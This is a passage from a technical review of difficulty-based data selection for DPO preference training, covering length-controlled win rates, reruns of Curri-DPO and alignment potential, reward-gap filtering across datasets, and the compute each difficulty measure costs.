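$$\log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} \approx \log\frac{p_{\text{LC}}}{1-p_{\text{LC}}} + L$$

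Here $p_{\text{raw}}$ and $p_{\text{LC}}$ are the raw and length-controlled win rates, and $L$ is the advantage due to length. The actual regression works prompt by prompt, so this gives only a rough estimate.

$L$ is about 0.67 for plain DPO, which doubles the odds of winning, and about 1.50 for Selective DPO, which multiplies them by 4.5. The first terms are almost equal, at −2.27 and −2.33. On this reading, the judge rated the two models' answers about equally apart from length, and Selective DPO won more often because its answers were longer.

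The result is the opposite on the Argilla data, where length multiplies plain DPO's odds of winning by about 4.6 and Selective DPO's by only 1.5. Selective DPO therefore has a lower raw win rate than plain DPO but a slightly higher one after correcting for length. This comparison was also fairer, because Pang and colleagues tried the same five learning rates for every method.

The contents of the two datasets may explain the reversal. In the easiest Argilla pairs that Gao and colleagues print, the rejected answers are long and childish, so keeping such pairs would teach a model to be brief. Whether selecting easy pairs makes answers longer depends on which answers are preferred in the dataset.

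A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes something useful, and the statistical correction may remove part of that benefit along with the judge's bias. Neither paper on Selective DPO lists average answer lengths, which would help readers interpret the difference.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports almost equal average answer lengths for its DPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1,909) and Gemma-2-9B-it (1,900). Correcting for length raised the Llama model's win rate from 39.49% to 41.84% but lowered the Gemma model's from 70.40% to 66.90%. Average length alone therefore doesn't determine whether the correction raises or lowers a model's win rate.

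The same Llama starting model reached only 19.53% after DPO in the table above. Results differ so much between papers that only comparisons within one set of tests are useful.

### Curri-DPO and alignment potential

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, using UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The win rates are against each model's own SFT version:

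| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 78.41% | 81.39% | 63.85% | 59.61% |
| Curri-DPO, GPT-4 scores | 75.01% | 79.77% | 62.35% | 62.51% |
| Curri-DPO, reward-model scores | 74.29% | 79.49% | 61.96% | 63.97% |
| Alignment potential | 80.88% | 85.30% | 71.11% | 66.55% |

With Vicuna and held-out UltraFeedback prompts added as tests, each version of Curri-DPO did worse than plain DPO in six of eight comparisons. The clearest exception was Arena-Hard with the Qwen model.

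The rerun may not have tested the full Curri-DPO method, which uses three pairs per prompt and an updated reference model. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset with one pair per prompt and describe Curri-DPO only as a way of ordering pairs. If they left out both features, their result is better evidence about sorting than about Curri-DPO, and it agrees with the original study's finding that sorting alone did little.

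The differences may also be mostly noise. In a separate experiment, the same group trained Llama-3.1-8B on the full set of about 61,000 pairs instead of the usual 48,908. The additional pairs were a sample of the same data with a similar mix of score gaps, so they should have made little difference, yet the AlpacaEval win rate fell 5.17 points, from 78.41% to 73.24%. Curri-DPO's deficits on AlpacaEval are smaller, at 3 to 4 points.

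The most successful rerun tested alignment potential, which favors pairs with a wide reward gap and a small implicit margin. Alignment potential beat plain DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 4 points on the Llama model and 5 to 7 on the Qwen model. The rerun used a different judge and newer models than Huang, Wu and colleagues used.

The effect of simpler selection by reward gap depended on both the model and the source of the scores. Keeping the 64% of pairs with the widest GPT-4 gaps raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate to 81.09%, but left the Qwen model's at 63.81%. On the 80 Vicuna questions, the Qwen model's win rate dropped from 62.14% to 52.19%. When the gaps came from a reward model instead, the Qwen model's win rate rose to 69.35% on AlpacaEval and 66.25% on Vicuna.

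The judge in this study was instructed to ignore answer length, but the published win-rate formula has no statistical correction for it. The 512-token limit on answers reduces length bias but doesn't remove it.

### Beyond UltraFeedback and small models

Most of the main experiments use UltraFeedback, so a method that works around that dataset's flaws could look more general than it is. But some of those flaws are common in other datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one. The paper's filter improved results across several models and benchmarks, but it also used prompt quality, so these gains don't show the effect of difficulty alone.

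*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compared selection by reward gap with selecting prompts by preference variance on two other datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT. Preference variance measures how much the predicted preference varies between different pairs of responses to a prompt. It consistently worked better for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether the scores came from a reward model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and its lead was largest with the 1B model. A wide reward gap is therefore less useful when the scores come from a weak judge.

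Qi and colleagues cover the widest range of data, with four datasets, but they trained only one model with DPO.

Language models judged almost all the chat results. GPT-4 also provided the UltraFeedback ratings, so a model trained on its clearest preferences may do especially well when a related model judges the answers. Human evaluation would help show whether such a model gives better answers or only agrees more closely with GPT-4. Li and Zhang used human annotators for one of their fixed curricula, but the main comparisons for Selective DPO, MixDPO and selection by small implicit margins did not use any.

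Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Li and Zhang's Llama-3-70B run is the main exception for general chat, and it tested a fixed curriculum instead of filtering.

How much larger models benefit from filtering depends on why hard pairs do harm. If those pairs exceed a small model's capacity, as Gao's group argues, a much larger model should need less filtering. If the pairs are mislabeled, filtering should remain useful at any size, and a larger model might fit the bad labels more easily. A filtering experiment at 70B that also checked the labels of the dropped pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

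### What each difficulty measure costs

The methods also differ in how much work they require before the final training run:

| Measure of difficulty | Additional work |
|---|---|
| Ratings already in the dataset | None |
| Margin from an existing pair of models | Four forward passes per preference pair |
| Prompt complexity, in Li and Zhang's grid | Ten sampled responses per prompt |
| Validation loss, in Selective DPO | Six scoring models, each trained on half of the data |

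A forward pass runs a model over a text without updating it. Qi and colleagues' scoring takes four forward passes per pair because two models each process two responses. An ordinary DPO update needs the same four passes, plus a backward pass through the model being trained for each response. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if all the models are the same size, an update takes about as much compute as eight forward passes. Scoring a dataset should therefore take about half as much compute as training on it once.

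Selective DPO takes about 3.5 times as much training as plain DPO, before counting the scoring passes. Training six models on half of the data each equals three full runs, and the final model adds another half run. Gao and colleagues estimate about 8 GPU hours on H100 chips for a 7B model, so the compute needed is modest at this scale.

Pang and colleagues report that Selective DPO adds only 20 minutes on eight H100s, compared with 40 minutes for training on the full dataset. At that speed, training the six scoring models would take about two hours, so the 20 minutes probably covers only the scoring.

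Sampling new responses is slower than scoring existing ones. Zhang and colleagues timed a method that samples eight responses to each of 48,908 prompts and scores them with a small reward model. This took 4 hours 34 minutes on one H100 with Llama-3.1-8B, while scoring the existing pairs with two models took 2 hours 14 minutes. At the same rate, sampling and scoring ten responses to each of 64,000 prompts would take about 7.5 hours.

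Reusing a dataset's existing ratings is free, but someone has to produce them first. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated about 256,000 responses. When Pang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset without such ratings, they had to pay for new ones from GPT-4o-mini or use the reward-model scores that came with the data. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was nearly the same either way, at 29.47% with the GPT-4o-mini ratings and 29.02% with the reward-model scores.
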